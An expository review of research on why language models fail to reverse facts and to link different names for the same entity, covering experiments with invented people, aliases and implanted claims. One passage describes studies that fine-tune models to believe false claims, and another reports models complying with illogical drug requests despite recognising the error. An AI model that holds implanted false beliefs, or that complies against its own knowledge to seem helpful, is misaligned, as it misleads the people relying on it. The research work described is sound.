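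With names, according to Wang and Sun, an entity has two unconnected representations. The lower layers build one when they read its name as a subject, and the upper layers build another when they prepare to predict its name. Wang and Sun call this *inconsistency*. They also describe a second defect, *entanglement*, in which learning about one entity disturbs what the model holds about another with a similar name. A model can't update its representation of an entity directly, only through weights that it shares with other entities. Wang and Sun calculate the effect for entities a and b that appear in the same training step:

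change in a = −η ‖α‖² g(a) − η (α · β) g(b)

Here α and β are the activations that the two names produce in the last feed-forward layer before the concept forms, and g(a) and g(b) are the gradients, so a should move in the direction −g(a). If α and β both have length 1 and their overlap α · β is 0.5, a also moves half a step in the direction −g(b), which is where b needed to go. If they don't overlap, a moves only in the direction −g(a).

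To correct the inconsistency, Wang and Sun trained a model to predict its own internal representation of the answer instead of the answer's name. This model could reverse facts, but it did worse as they added layers and as more entities shared a first or last name. With 20 entities sharing each token, deeper versions scored almost zero. Making the model wider helped only a little. Replacing one layer with a *memory layer* helped much more. This layer in effect gives every distinct name its own slot, which removes the overlap. Adding a memory layer to an ordinary language model had no effect, which suggests that the inconsistency is the main obstacle and that entanglement matters only once the inconsistency is fixed.

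These experiments used invented facts, and the successful design required the researchers to specify where in the network the model's concepts would be. The results show that a transformer can hold a shared representation that serves both directions, not that GPT-4 or any other deployed model has one. If Wang and Sun are right, ordinary language models lack the state required by the retrieval limit explanation, because an entity read as a subject and the same entity predicted as an answer have no common representation for a fact to attach to. They therefore think that reversing training sentences or hiding words sidesteps the problem, since the model still doesn't store the two directions as a single fact. Coda-Forno and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this view.

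Wang and Sun also note a drawback of the memory layer. It works because every name in their data belongs to a different entity, and they say it would impede learning if the data contained synonyms. David Guetta and Jack Back would get separate slots, so a fact learned under one name would not be stored with the other. The layer makes facts easier to reverse by keeping similar names apart, but a model also needs to bring some very different names together to recognize that they refer to one person.

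## When a model can use a fact it cannot recall in reverse

Comparisons of internal vectors suggest that networks store the two directions of a fact separately. The best evidence for a limit on retrieval comes from behaviour. Some models that can't produce a name from a description can still pick the name out of a list, and models can usually reverse a fact when it is in the prompt.

### Recall and recognition

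An open question tests recall, and a list of options tests recognition. Someone at a concert may be unable to name the composer but recognize the name on hearing it. In such cases we normally conclude that the person had the memory and that the open question was a poor cue for it.

The same reasoning seems to apply to language models. Suppose that training on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" only made the description more probable after the name. If the model then had to choose the director of "A Journey Through Time" from four names, it could only guess, and it should be right about 25% of the time. If it is right far more often, it must have learned something in training that it can use to answer the reversed question. On this view, the zero scores in Berglund and colleagues' experiment with invented people show only that the models could not recall the names.

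### Multiple-choice questions about invented people

In *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran this test on the same invented people. They fine-tuned six chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights, from the LLaMA, Vicuna and Mistral families, on the name-first and description-first sentences together, leaving out people whose facts appeared in both orders. They then asked about each fact in an open question and a four-option multiple-choice question. The wrong options came from the same training group as the right one, so a model could not find the answer by noticing which names had followed descriptions in training.

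The table gives the range across the six models. For open questions, the score is the share of the expected words that appeared in the response, so a wrong answer can earn a few points.

| Order in training | Question gives | Open question | Four options (chance is 25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 92–97% (forward) | 65–75% |
| Name first | Description | 0–4% (reverse) | 65–78% |
| Description first | Description | 85–94% (forward) | 22–31% |
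| Description first | Name | 5–11% (reverse) | 24–28% |

The models show the reversal curse on open-ended questions. For facts stated with the name first, they answer reversed multiple-choice questions as well as forward ones. But they do worse on forward questions in multiple choice than in the open-ended format, where they scored above 90%.

On description-first facts, all six models did worse on multiple-choice questions than on open ones, which people rarely do. Their multiple-choice scores were close to chance. For example, when asked openly who composed "Abyssal Melodies", the fine-tuned LLaMA2-13B correctly answered "Uriah Hawthorne", but when asked to choose between Hawthorne and three other people, it chose Leona Hargrove. Lin and colleagues also tested two models with 70 billion weights and found the same pattern. LLaMA3-70B scored 96% on the open questions and 27% with options.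 General damage from fine-tuning was probably not the cause, because scores on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, changed by no more than 1.1 points in the five of the six smaller models for which Lin and colleagues report them.

Lin and colleagues conclude that the curse is mainly a weakness in backward recall. They take the models' success on name-first facts as a counterexample to the claim that models can't grasp that A and B are equivalent. Their conclusion depends on how the models found the right option.

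### The bias towards names

Lin and colleagues propose that a *thinking bias* explains the gap between the two groups of facts. When a question is about a person, the model starts from the names in the prompt and recalls what it has learned about each. This works if the training text put the name first, but if the description came first, the model has to recall the fact in reverse, from "Uriah Hawthorne" to the description, which it can't do.

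In their first test, Lin and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompts, which tell a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. The prompt told the model to write down the most relevant fact it knew and then choose an option, and they counted how often that fact had a name as its subject. The informative cases are questions that give a description and offer four names, because the model could just as easily start from the description. Four fine-tuned models started from a name in 82% to 97% of these cases for name-first facts and in 71% to 89% for description-first facts. The original chat models, before fine-tuning, did so in at least 91% of similar questions about real celebrities such as J. K. Rowling.

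The other test looked inside LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B. For each layer, Lin and colleagues computed a *saliency score* for every connection between two tokens:

I = | Σ A(h) × ∂L/∂A(h) |, summing over the attention heads h

A(h) is the attention weight that head h gives to the connection, and ∂L/∂A(h) is how fast the loss changes with that weight. A connection scores highly if the model relies on it and a small change to it would alter the answer. In the middle and later layers, the connections from names to the answer scored much higher than those from descriptions.

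Length may distort this measure. The score for a name or description is an average over its tokens, and a long description contains words such as "the" and "of" that carry little information and lower the average. Lin and colleagues checked whether length affects accuracy by repeating the experiment with very long names, such as "Archibald Wolfgang Montgomery Beauregard Fitzwilliam the Third". Multiple-choice accuracy was 52% to 61% on name-first facts and 23% to 28% on description-first facts, so length doesn't explain the difference in accuracy between the two groups, though it may still affect the saliency scores.

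The bias may come from ordinary text. In a sample of 16,400 English Wikipedia articles, about 77% of the usable sentences that mentioned a person by name had the name as their subject. Lin and colleagues say they would need a model's full training text, or a model trained from scratch, to measure how much this contributes. The bias isn't limited to names of people. When they replaced people with invented novels and their plots, models could answer multiple-choice questions only if the title had come before the plot.

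None of their attempts to remove the bias worked. Training on the description-first facts for 20 passes instead of 3 left multiple-choice accuracy near chance. They also added description-first facts about new invented people to the training data, along with multiple-choice questions about those people and the correct answers. The models learned to answer questions about the new people but remained near chance on the original ones. The gap-filling objective that Lv and colleagues had used to overcome the reversal curse raised the open reverse score on name-first facts to about 90%, as Lv and colleagues would have predicted, but multiple-choice scores on description-first facts were still only 25% to 33%.

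### One question worked through

If models start from names, they may be able to answer the reversed question with a one-way association. One of the test questions asks for the director of "A Journey Through Time" and offers four people:

- Daphne Barrington
- Mallory Blackwood
- Fallon Huxley
- Cora Bellingham

Without the options, the fine-tuned LLaMA2-13B answered "Cora Bellingham". With them, it chose Barrington. Suppose that the model has stored only the link from each name to its own description. It can take each name on the list, recall the description that goes with it, and compare that with the description in the question. If any of the four is equally likely to be the answer before one looks at the description, then

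P(name | description) = P(description | name) ÷ Σ P(description | other or same name), summing over the four options

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the model gives the description a probability of 0.6 after "Daphne Barrington" and 0.002 after each of the other three names. Barrington's share is then 0.6 ÷ 0.606, or 99%. Even if the description had a probability of only 0.01 after her name, her share would be 0.01 ÷ 0.016, or about 63%. The model can therefore do well on the reversed question without any link from the description to the name. This method doesn't work for the open question, because the model would first need to generate Barrington's name as a candidate.

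One-way storage also predicts success at recognition, so the argument from recognition fails for name-first facts. Success does show that the model can do more than continue the sentences it was trained on, because it has to compare a recalled description with the one in the question.

One-way storage alone doesn't explain the description-first results, because the model has a link from "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" to Hawthorne and the question contains that description. If we also assume that models start from names when the question contains them, one-way storage accounts for every cell of the table, since the model has no link from "Uriah Hawthorne" to the description.

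Lin and colleagues consider the rival explanation that models choose the option that occurred most often alongside the description in training. They argue that the description-first results count against it, because Hawthorne and his symphony occurred together as often as Barrington and her film, so counting co-occurrences should work equally well for both. The same argument counts against a single state that the model could reach from either the name or the description, since such a state should also have worked for both groups.

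A defender of the retrieval limit can answer that the state exists but Hawthorne's name doesn't reach it, because the name came last in training. This is consistent with the results, but so is a one-way link. Both predict the same answers if the model can reach the state only from whichever half of the fact came first in training. These experiments therefore give no reason to prefer the defender's explanation.

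The results also affect how to measure a model's credence. Hofweber and colleagues use the ratio of affirmations to denials in response to a question that contains the whole proposition, so their measure is closer to a multiple-choice test than to an open question. For Barrington's film, it might well give similar credences for both wordings, which would shrink the gap that premise 3 describes. For Hawthorne's symphony, it might make the model look ignorant of a fact it can state unprompted. Neither multiple-choice nor open questions consistently give the model better results.

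### Scoring options that the model can't see

If the options help by acting as forward cues, the advantage should disappear when the model is scored on the same options without seeing them. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) scored answers this way in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave the model the question, calculated the probability of each candidate answer as a continuation, and counted the most probable one as the model's choice. The prompt contained no name that could act as a forward cue.

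Researchers fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on Berglund and colleagues' invented people, introducing some only with the name first and others in both orders. When asked to match a name-first person to their description, the model scored near zero, far below the 25% expected from guessing. It always chose names it had learned to predict after a description, whichever description was in the question.

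This agrees with the worked question. Models got 65% to 78% of reversed questions right when the options were displayed, and accuracy fell to almost zero when they were hidden. The two studies used different models and chose the wrong options differently, so the comparison is not exact. In Lampinen and colleagues' test, the hidden options could include names that had followed descriptions in training, which explains why the model did worse than chance. But Berglund and colleagues' likelihood test also compared candidate names without displaying them, and found no preference for the right one. Testing the same fine-tuned model on the same options, both displayed and hidden, would show how much of the recognition result depends on forward cues.

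### Facts in the prompt

Models have little trouble reversing a fact that appears in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues gave GPT-3 three worked examples, then a statement in one order and a question in the other. Three of the four model sizes scored 100% in both directions, and the smallest missed only one description-first fact in thirty. This is an easy test because the answer is in the prompt, next to the words that the question repeats.

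Lampinen and colleagues made the test harder by putting a whole training set into the prompt, so that the model had to find the right fact among many. Gemini 1.5 Flash reversed facts about the invented people almost perfectly, with the options still hidden. It had scored near chance before seeing the data, so it could not already have known the answers.

These results bear on premise 1 of the argument from the failures, which covers only sentences that the model understands as expressing the same proposition. A model that can turn "A is B" into "B is A" on request almost certainly understands reversal in general, but it fails to apply this ability to facts stored in its weights. A transformer can compare any two passages in its prompt, regardless of their order, while a training step on "A is B" strengthens only the prediction of B from A.

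Gemini did significantly worse at in-context reversal when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. They suggest that models use long prompts less well when they don't already know what the words mean. On a separate set of comparisons between nonsense creatures, putting the facts in the prompt still worked better than fine-tuning, but by a smaller margin.

### Training on the model's own inferences

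Since the model could infer reversals from its prompt, Lampinen and colleagues used those inferences as training data. They used two kinds of prompt:

- A *local* prompt showed the model one sentence at a time and asked for rephrasings and anything that followed from it. One of its examples turned "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips".
- A *global* prompt showed the model the whole training set and asked it to work out what a particular document implied in the light of the others.

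They fine-tuned the model on the original text plus this output. Its accuracy on reversed questions about the invented people rose from near zero to about the level it had reached when the facts were in its prompt. The model itself had written the extra sentences, which added no new facts.

The model could read the training text while it wrote the new sentences, so the result need not mean that it gained access to something it already knew. Lampinen and colleagues say that information about reversals was always hidden in the data and that the extra step made it more accessible. But that information was in the text, and they did not recover the reversals from a model that had already learned the facts by fine-tuning. The new sentences put the reverse order into the training data, and the objective then trained the reverse link in the usual way. This is what one would expect if each direction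 needs its own entry, as *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* suggests.

Another result in the same study is better evidence for partial links. Lampinen and colleagues invented a world of 110 kinds of animals and objects that kept the structure of real categories but replaced the real nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. They described the properties and relations of these things in short articles. Ordinary fine-tuning on the articles gave above-chance accuracy on reversals such as going from "gruds are a type of abmes" to "abmes include gruds". The wrong options stood in the same relation to something else, so the model could not rely on which words usually go together.

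Lampinen and colleagues think that other facts may have helped the model connect a fact with its reverse indirectly. If a model has learned that birds include eagles and also that eagles have wings, the wings may help it connect eagles with birds. Berglund and colleagues' invented people had only one description each, so no such indirect connection was available, which would explain why their models showed no increase at all. If this explanation is right, the model succeeded through links between related facts, and a fact and its reverse still have no direct connection. Partly linked storage allows for this, but the gain was modest, and both in-context learning and training on the added inferences did substantially better.

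### Writing out the fact before answering

Chain-of-thought could help a model answer a reversed question by copying the fact from its weights into its context, where the model can easily reverse it. For example, the model could write "Daphne Barrington directed 'A Journey Through Time'" before it answers. To write this, the model only needs to recall the fact forwards, but it has to start from the name, which the reversed question asks for.

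Lin and colleagues' prompts told models to write down a relevant fact before choosing an option, which should have been ideal for this because the names were in the text. The table compares the four tested models' accuracy with and without this step.

| Order in training | Question gives | Answering directly | Writing down a fact first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Name | 65–68% | 79–97% |
| Name first | Description | 65–72% | 33–60% |
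| Description first | Description | 25–29% | 28–48% |
| Description first | Name | 26–28% | 19–30% |

For name-first facts, writing down a fact before answering helped all four models when the question gave the name, but hurt all four when the question was reversed and gave the description. The prompt asked for a single fact, so the model had to settle on one of the four names before comparing them. It could then complete the sentence by copying the description from the question. For example, LLaMA2-13B falsely wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed "Abyssal Melodies", then chose him. Asking the model to recall what it knew about each person in turn might have worked better.

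The improvement in the third row fits this account. In 11% to 29% of these cases, the models wrote a fact that didn't begin with a name, and for description-first facts the description leads to the right person.

In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning helped GPT-5 more on reverse questions than on forward ones. One explanation is that the model listed possible answers itself and then recognized the right one. Asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a model could recall that the club was in Manchester, list bands from the city, and check where each of them first played. Every step would use a forward link. This would work less well for obscure facts, where the right name might never make the list. The gain from reasoning is compatible with one-way storage, although it could equally reflect better access to a shared state.

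### Facts that spread beyond their wording

Research on *implanted facts*, which are usually false claims that researchers train a model to accept, gives a very different impression of how well models generalise. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 such claims in Llama 3.3 (70 billion weights), one at a time. For each claim, they had a language model write tens of thousands of documents in which the claim was true, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and fine-tuned Llama on these and ordinary web text.

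One implanted claim was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. To test whether this claim affected the model's answers on related tasks, Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, describe safety procedures in a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. The model's answers were usually consistent with the implanted claims, except when a claim was wildly implausible. The model also mostly kept to the claims when another model argued against them, or when the prompt warned that the model had just been trained on something false.

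These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model stores facts only as particular strings, since completing an oven program is a different task from predicting the text of a newspaper article. But they don't conflict with the reversal curse. In the cake example, every task mentions baking and requires the temperature, which is the forward direction of the claim. A one-way link from cakes to 450°F could influence all three answers. The tests measure how widely the model applies a fact when given its subject, but not whether it can recall the subject from the rest of the fact.

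The training text also differed. Berglund and colleagues used only paraphrases that kept a fixed order. Slocum and colleagues found that training on varied documents made a claim generalize further than training on paraphrases of a description of it, and documents that discuss a claim from many angles probably state it in more than one order. Reversed sentences in the data may therefore partly explain Slocum and colleagues' success.

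Llama used a claim placed in the prompt about as readily in its tasks as a trained one, but held to it less firmly, often abandoning it when challenged. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, found that Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, almost always named the prompt as its source when it went along with a false claim there. They then fine-tuned it on documents about many different claims, with each document preceded by the claim it was about. The more claims they used, the more often the model treated a new claim in the prompt as its own knowledge. On simple questions, the share of answers that did so rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 claims. When a question presupposed the truth or a user pushed back, the model still abandoned the claim more often than models with the claim trained into their weights.

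A model's ability to reverse a sentence in its prompt is therefore a poor guide to what the model believes. The model can work out what the sentence implies without believing it, as a person reading a novel can.

Whether a model treats an implanted claim as true can also depend on how the question is put. Slocum and colleagues trained a model on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance divides the force by eight instead of four. The model used this law to solve physics problems, but when they showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it could identify the law as false. Failed recall does not explain the difference, since the text stated the law, and neither does the direction of the sentence.

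## How models treat different names for the same thing

Reversing a question changes both the cue and the answer, while replacing "David Guetta" with "Jack Back" changes only the name and leaves the answer the same. Changing names should therefore be a cleaner test of whether a model's answers depend on particular strings. But a model may not know that both names belong to one man, in which case its mistake is no worse than Pierre's mistake about London.

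### Questions that differ only in a name

Nishida and colleagues tested names with RedirectQA, a dataset they built from Wikipedia's redirect pages, which send readers from one name to an article under another. Looking up "NYT", for example, leads to "The New York Times". Wikipedia's editors often label these pages by type, and the team used the labels to identify pseudonyms, birth names, misspellings and other kinds of names. Some redirects don't link two names for the same thing (a book's title may lead to the article about its author), so the team chose 33 suitable categories by hand. They also discarded any alias that was the English label of something else in Wikidata, the database that supplied the facts.

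This left 14,672 facts, each linking a subject to an answer by one of 16 relations, such as occupation or place of birth. Pairing each fact with its subject's canonical name and aliases gave 30,560 combinations. Nishida's team wrote each combination as a question in two wordings and tested 13 models released by 2025, from small open ones to OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They counted a pair of names as consistent if the model was right under both or wrong under both.

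| Type of alias | Combinations | Example | Consistency with the canonical name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative names and abbreviations | 8,667 | "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder | Lowest |
| Spelling variants | 4,928 | "Nicolas Sarközy" for Nicolas Sarkozy | Highest |
| Typical errors | 2,884 | "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo | Usually in between |

Models found initialisms such as "NYT" especially hard. They did better with long versions of a name, perhaps because these contain words that help to identify the thing. Larger models were usually more consistent than smaller ones in the same family, but none was perfectly consistent. The pattern was much the same for both wordings of the questions.

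Aliases sometimes work better than canonical names. Pythia-12B answered "baseball" when asked which sport José García Castro plays, but correctly answered "soccer" when the question called him Pepillo II. Wikipedia's editors choose titles to suit readers, and a title may not be the name used where the training text states the fact. A single wrong letter can also change the answer. The model correctly called Stan Coveleski a baseball player but called "Stan Covaleski" an actor, the same answer it gave for Jack Back. "Actor" looks like the model's default guess for unfamiliar names, so its answer about Jack Back is poor evidence that it holds a false belief about him.

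The figure of 23.7% inconsistent pairs, which Nishida and colleagues use to motivate the dataset, comes from a preliminary test. They added redirects to PopQA, an existing set of factual questions, and compared Pythia-12B's answers on 14,489 pairs of names:

| | Right under the canonical name | Wrong under the canonical name |
|---|---|---|
| Right under the alias | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong under the alias | 2,821 | 6,775 |

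The inconsistent pairs are the 2,821 that the model got right only under the canonical name and the 608 that it got right only under the alias. Nearly half of all pairs count as consistent only because the model was wrong both times, possibly with two different wrong answers. Of the 7,106 facts it got right under the canonical name, it got 39.7% wrong under the alias, so the overall inconsistency rate understates how often the model fails on a fact when the name changes.

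In the same table, the model's answers under the two names are far from independent. It was right under the alias for 60.3% of the facts it got right under the canonical name, but for only 8.2% of those it got wrong. Separate storage could still explain this if more is written about famous people under all their names, or if some questions are easier to guess.

RedirectQA records whether an answer is right, not how probable it was. Suppose a model gives "DJ" a probability of 0.31 and "actor" 0.30 under one name, and the reverse under the other. The answer changes although each probability differs by only 0.01. Premise 3 requires a sharp difference in the probabilities, so a count of changed answers can't establish it.

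### Counting the person and counting the name

Nishida and colleagues tested whether text about a person under other names helps a model answer questions that use an alias. They used models whose training text is public. Pythia was trained on about 300 billion tokens. They used a program to match names in this text to Wikipedia articles, then made two counts for each question. The *entity frequency* is how often the text mentions the person or thing under any name, and the *name frequency* is how often it does so under the exact name in the question. They kept the 4,284 combinations for which both counts were above zero.

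For Pythia-12B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.218 with the logarithm of entity frequency and 0.183 with the logarithm of name frequency. These figures alone don't settle much, because people whom texts mention often also tend to have common names in those texts. A *partial correlation* measures what remains of one relationship after removing the part that a third quantity explains. With A for accuracy, E for the logarithm of entity frequency and N for the logarithm of name frequency:

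r(E, A given N) = (r(E, A) − r(E, N) × r(N, A)) ÷ √((1 − r(E, N)²) × (1 − r(N, A)²))

The published figures imply that r(E, N) is about 0.56, which gives

(0.218 − 0.56 × 0.183) ÷ √((1 − 0.56²) × (1 − 0.183²)) ≈ 0.142

So among questions whose names are equally common, the model does better on people whom the text mentions more often in total. Exchanging E and N gives the partial correlation for name frequency, which is 0.074. The balance between the two differs across models and types of name:

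| Model | Names tested | Entity frequency, name frequency held fixed | Name frequency, entity frequency held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | All | 0.142 | 0.074 |
| Pythia-12B | Canonical only | 0.148 | −0.009 |
| Pythia-12B | Aliases only | 0.146 | 0.064 |
| OLMo 2 32B | All | 0.064 | 0.083 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Canonical only | 0.113 | −0.032 |
| OLMo 2 32B | Aliases only | 0.065 | 0.114 |

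Nishida and colleagues reject the idea that models memorise each name independently. If a model stored facts about David Guetta separately from facts about Jack Back, another name he uses, text that calls him Guetta would not help it answer questions about Jack Back. The partial correlation for entity frequency, with name frequency held fixed, should then be close to zero. It was positive and statistically significant in all ten models they analysed. The result is clearest for canonical names, where the count of the name added almost nothing to the count of the person.

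These correlations are weak. A partial correlation of 0.142 accounts for about 2% of the variation in accuracy that name frequency leaves unexplained, and part of that correlation could come from measurement error. The program that matches names to articles makes mistakes, so entity frequency could predict accuracy merely by compensating for errors in the name counts. Very rare aliases are the most likely to be miscounted. When Nishida and colleagues kept only aliases with more than ten mentions, the partial correlation for entity frequency in Pythia-12B rose from 0.146 to 0.165. This makes measurement error a less likely explanation, although counts above ten can also be wrong.

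The results could also reflect a retrieval limit. Suppose a model has one state for each fact, which strengthens with every mention of the person, and each name is a cue that strengthens with its own use. Then the frequency of the person and the frequency of the name would both matter, as they do. The analysis is therefore evidence against fully separate storage, but it doesn't distinguish separate entries that influence one another from a single state that some names reach more easily than others.

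The number of times a text mentions a person is also only a rough guide to how often it states a particular fact. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, measured this more directly. They annotated which people and things each passage of English Wikipedia mentions, then trained 12 models of up to one billion weights on it. The annotations include indirect mentions, so they record that "the team" in one article means the Buffalo Bills and that "Buffalo" is sometimes the team and sometimes the city. The number of passages that mention both the subject and the answer correlated better with the largest model's accuracy than the other measures they compared, including counts of either one alone and views of their Wikipedia pages.

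Gottesman and colleagues then asked whether it matters how a passage refers to the subject and the answer. They separated explicit mentions, such as "Donald Trump", from implicit ones, such as "the 47th president" or "he". Among facts that appeared in ten to a thousand passages, explicit mentions of both subject and answer were slightly more common for those the model got right than for those it got wrong. The gap was wider for facts with more than a thousand passages. There was no difference for rare facts, because the text always mentioned both explicitly.

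If every way of referring to a person or thing strengthened the same state equally, explicit mentions would have no advantage. But passages that name both people or things may also state the fact more plainly, and the comparison can't separate these explanations. To separate them, Gottesman and colleagues propose replacing implicit mentions with explicit ones in the training text and retraining the model.

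### Unknown and unused identities

A model may answer differently under two names because it has never connected them. If it hasn't connected Jack Back with David Guetta, it has no reason to apply what it has learned about one to the other. This is an *unknown identity*. With an *unused identity*, the model would say that they are the same man but still answers differently. Only unused identities bear on premise 3, because premise 1 exempts names that the model doesn't connect. The figures from RedirectQA combine both cases.

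A test that isolates unused identities would have four steps:

1. Ask the model for a fact under each of the two names.
2. Ask it in a separate conversation whether the names belong to the same thing, mixing in pairs that don't.
3. Keep only the pairs whose identity the model affirms.
4. Compare how often its answers differ for these pairs with how often they differ when the name stays the same and only the rest of the question is reworded.

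The last step is necessary because models sometimes change their answers for reasons unrelated to names. If answers differed for 15% of the affirmed pairs and rewording alone changed 6%, about nine percentage points would be due to the name.

Nishida and colleagues carried out something like the second step on Pythia-12B. They asked questions such as "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" and added two false pairs for every true one. They made the false pairs either by changing a single character of a name or by substituting a similar but different person or thing. The model was right about 33.4% of the true pairs and 71.1% of the false ones. The average of the two is 52.2%, compared with 50% for guessing.

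Using these answers to pick out the true pairs would be little better than choosing at random. If every answer was a yes or a no, the model said yes to 33.4% of the true pairs and 28.9% of the false ones. In a set with equal numbers of both, a "yes" would be correct only about 54% of the time (0.334 ÷ 0.623).

In the probe, the model affirmed 38.6% of the alternative names and abbreviations but only 30.5% of the spelling variants, although its factual answers carried over best between spelling variants. So facts can carry over from one name to another without the model affirming that the names match. Two spellings of a name share most of their characters, which may be enough for the model to recall under one spelling what it learned under the other. Some of the probe's questions were also unfair, because a misspelled name with one more character changed is arguably still a misspelling of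 that name.

A "no" doesn't always mean that the model lacks the connection. Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, collected 601 pairs of names, each made up of a person's canonical name and an alias, birth name, pseudonym or nickname. They asked several models whether both names belonged to the same person. With English questions and names in Latin letters, two of the models compared as follows:

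| Model | Said yes to a true pair | Said yes to a false pair |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.3% | 0.4% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 98.1% | 58.5% |

Qwen answers yes only when the evidence is strong, while Gemma answers yes on little evidence. A test that kept only the pairs each model affirmed would discard many identities that Qwen can detect and accept many that Gemma can't.

Gopal and colleagues therefore looked at the scores behind Qwen's answers. They asked the questions in Marathi with the names in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi. Qwen rejected nearly every pair, so its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on true and false pairs, was 52.5%. Adding the same constant to the difference between its "yes" and "no" scores for every pair raised balanced accuracy to 87.9%. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal vectors reached 93.3%, so the constant closed 87% of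 the gap between the raw answers and the classifier. Qwen's scores did separate true pairs from false ones, and most of the failure came from its threshold for answering "yes".

Some of this ability may come from spelling rather than from knowing who the people are. A classifier given only five features of the names, such as how many characters they share, also reached 93.3%. When Gopal and colleagues made the false pairs look more like the true ones, the spelling classifier fell to 79.6%, while a classifier on the internal vectors still reached 90.8%. They didn't ask the model for facts about the people, so their study improves the second and third steps of the isolating test but doesn't complete it.

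The test also needs invented names as a control. *When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna claimed to recognise a specific person for 14–20% of invented names. A model that does this might also affirm that the invented person has an alias.

Nobody seems to have published the whole test for two names within one language. The closest study, *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency* (2025), checks whether a model can translate the name of a fact's subject or answer between two languages, and whether it recalls the fact in both. Translation ability and consistent recall were strongly correlated, and the facts that models recalled consistently were mainly ones whose names they could translate. This suggests that many failures across languages occur because the model doesn't know that the two names refer to the same thing. But the argument depends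 on how often a model recalls a fact in only one of the languages when it can translate the names.

### What drug names add

Drugs usually have a generic name and at least one brand name, so they seem to provide many pairs of names that a well-read model should know refer to the same thing. In an early study, *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) swapped the two kinds of name in medical exam questions, using pairs that physicians had checked. The models' scores fell by 1–10%. The models are now old, and the study didn't check whether they accepted that the names in each pair refer to the same drug.

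Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the exam questions also appeared in the models' training text. If so, a model could have memorised some questions with their answers, and a new drug name would disturb its memory of the question. The model would then be sensitive to the wording of the exam rather than the wording of a fact about the drug. A person who had memorised an answer sheet could make the same mistake without having any confused beliefs about medicine.

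A model can also infer some facts about a drug from its generic name. Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) points out that endings such as "-pril" and "-olol" encode a drug's class. Tests of the open model Olmo 3 on a range of drugs found little sign of drug-specific knowledge for 51–59% of them, and for another 12–18% the model appeared to work out its answers from parts of the name. So when a model gives a drug's class correctly under the generic name but not the brand name, it may have inferred the class from the generic name rather than stored a fact that it can't retrieve under the brand name. The same problem could affect RedirectQA, because a person's name often hints at their country of birth.

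*When helpfulness backfires* comes closer to showing that models can know two names refer to the same thing and fail to use that knowledge. It drew on a list of 550 drugs with matched brand and generic names and gave models illogical requests about a selection of them. The models often complied even when they had the knowledge to recognise the mistake. A person who knows that two names stand for one drug should refuse a request that treats them as different drugs. But the models may have recognised the mistake and complied anyway because their training rewards helpfulness, so their compliance doesn't show that they assign different probabilities to one claim under two names.

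### Teaching the model a new name

Researchers can also teach the model an alias themselves, so that it has been told that both names refer to the same thing. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) replaced the names of famous people with random strings and fine-tuned models on short definitions that linked each string to a person. Each definition carried a tag that indicated whether it agreed with the questions and answers in the training data. The researchers then introduced new strings through definitions alone and asked the models questions that used those strings in place of the people's names.

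The models did better on strings whose definitions carried the reliable tag. The training text linked these strings to the people's names but contained no other information about them. To answer, a model had to combine the definition with facts it had learned earlier under the person's usual name. Storage tied strictly to strings can't explain this, because those facts had never appeared in training with the new strings.

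In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) left out the definition as well. They fine-tuned a model on distances between a code-named city and cities the model already knew. Without any examples or written reasoning in the prompt, the model could then say that the unknown city was Paris and answer further questions about it. They also found that this kind of inference was unreliable, particularly in smaller models. When the inference works, it is hard to explain as a link between two strings, because the training text never presented the code name and "Paris" as names for one place.

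The RippleEdits benchmark, which Cohen, Biran and colleagues presented in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023), tests whether a fact edited under a subject's usual name also changes under an existing alias. Editing methods generally did much better on these questions than on those that required the model to combine the new fact with another. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, found that edits hardly ever carried over to reverse questions. One plausible reason is that two names for a subject produce similar keys, whereas a reverse question starts from the answer and produces a different key.

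None of these experiments measures how much accuracy a model loses when a question uses the new name. A test of premise 3 would compare accuracy under the usual name with accuracy under the taught alias, using only aliases that the model can correctly identify when asked. Equal accuracy would show no identities that the model knows but fails to use. A persistent gap would be better evidence for the argument than anything in RedirectQA, because it couldn't be explained by the model not knowing what the alias refers to.

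### Whether names converge inside the network

If a model connects two names, their vectors might be similar. Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, looked for this in five models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3 with 8 billion weights. They collected sentences that mention the same person or thing under various names, and took the model's vector for each mention. A left-to-right model processes a name before the words that follow it, so they gave it every sentence twice and used the vector from the second copy.

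They then drew a region around the average vector for each person or thing and measured two quantities:

- *Purity*, which corresponds to precision, is the share of vectors in the region that belong to that person or thing.
- *Inverse purity*, which corresponds to recall, is the share of its mentions that fall inside the region.

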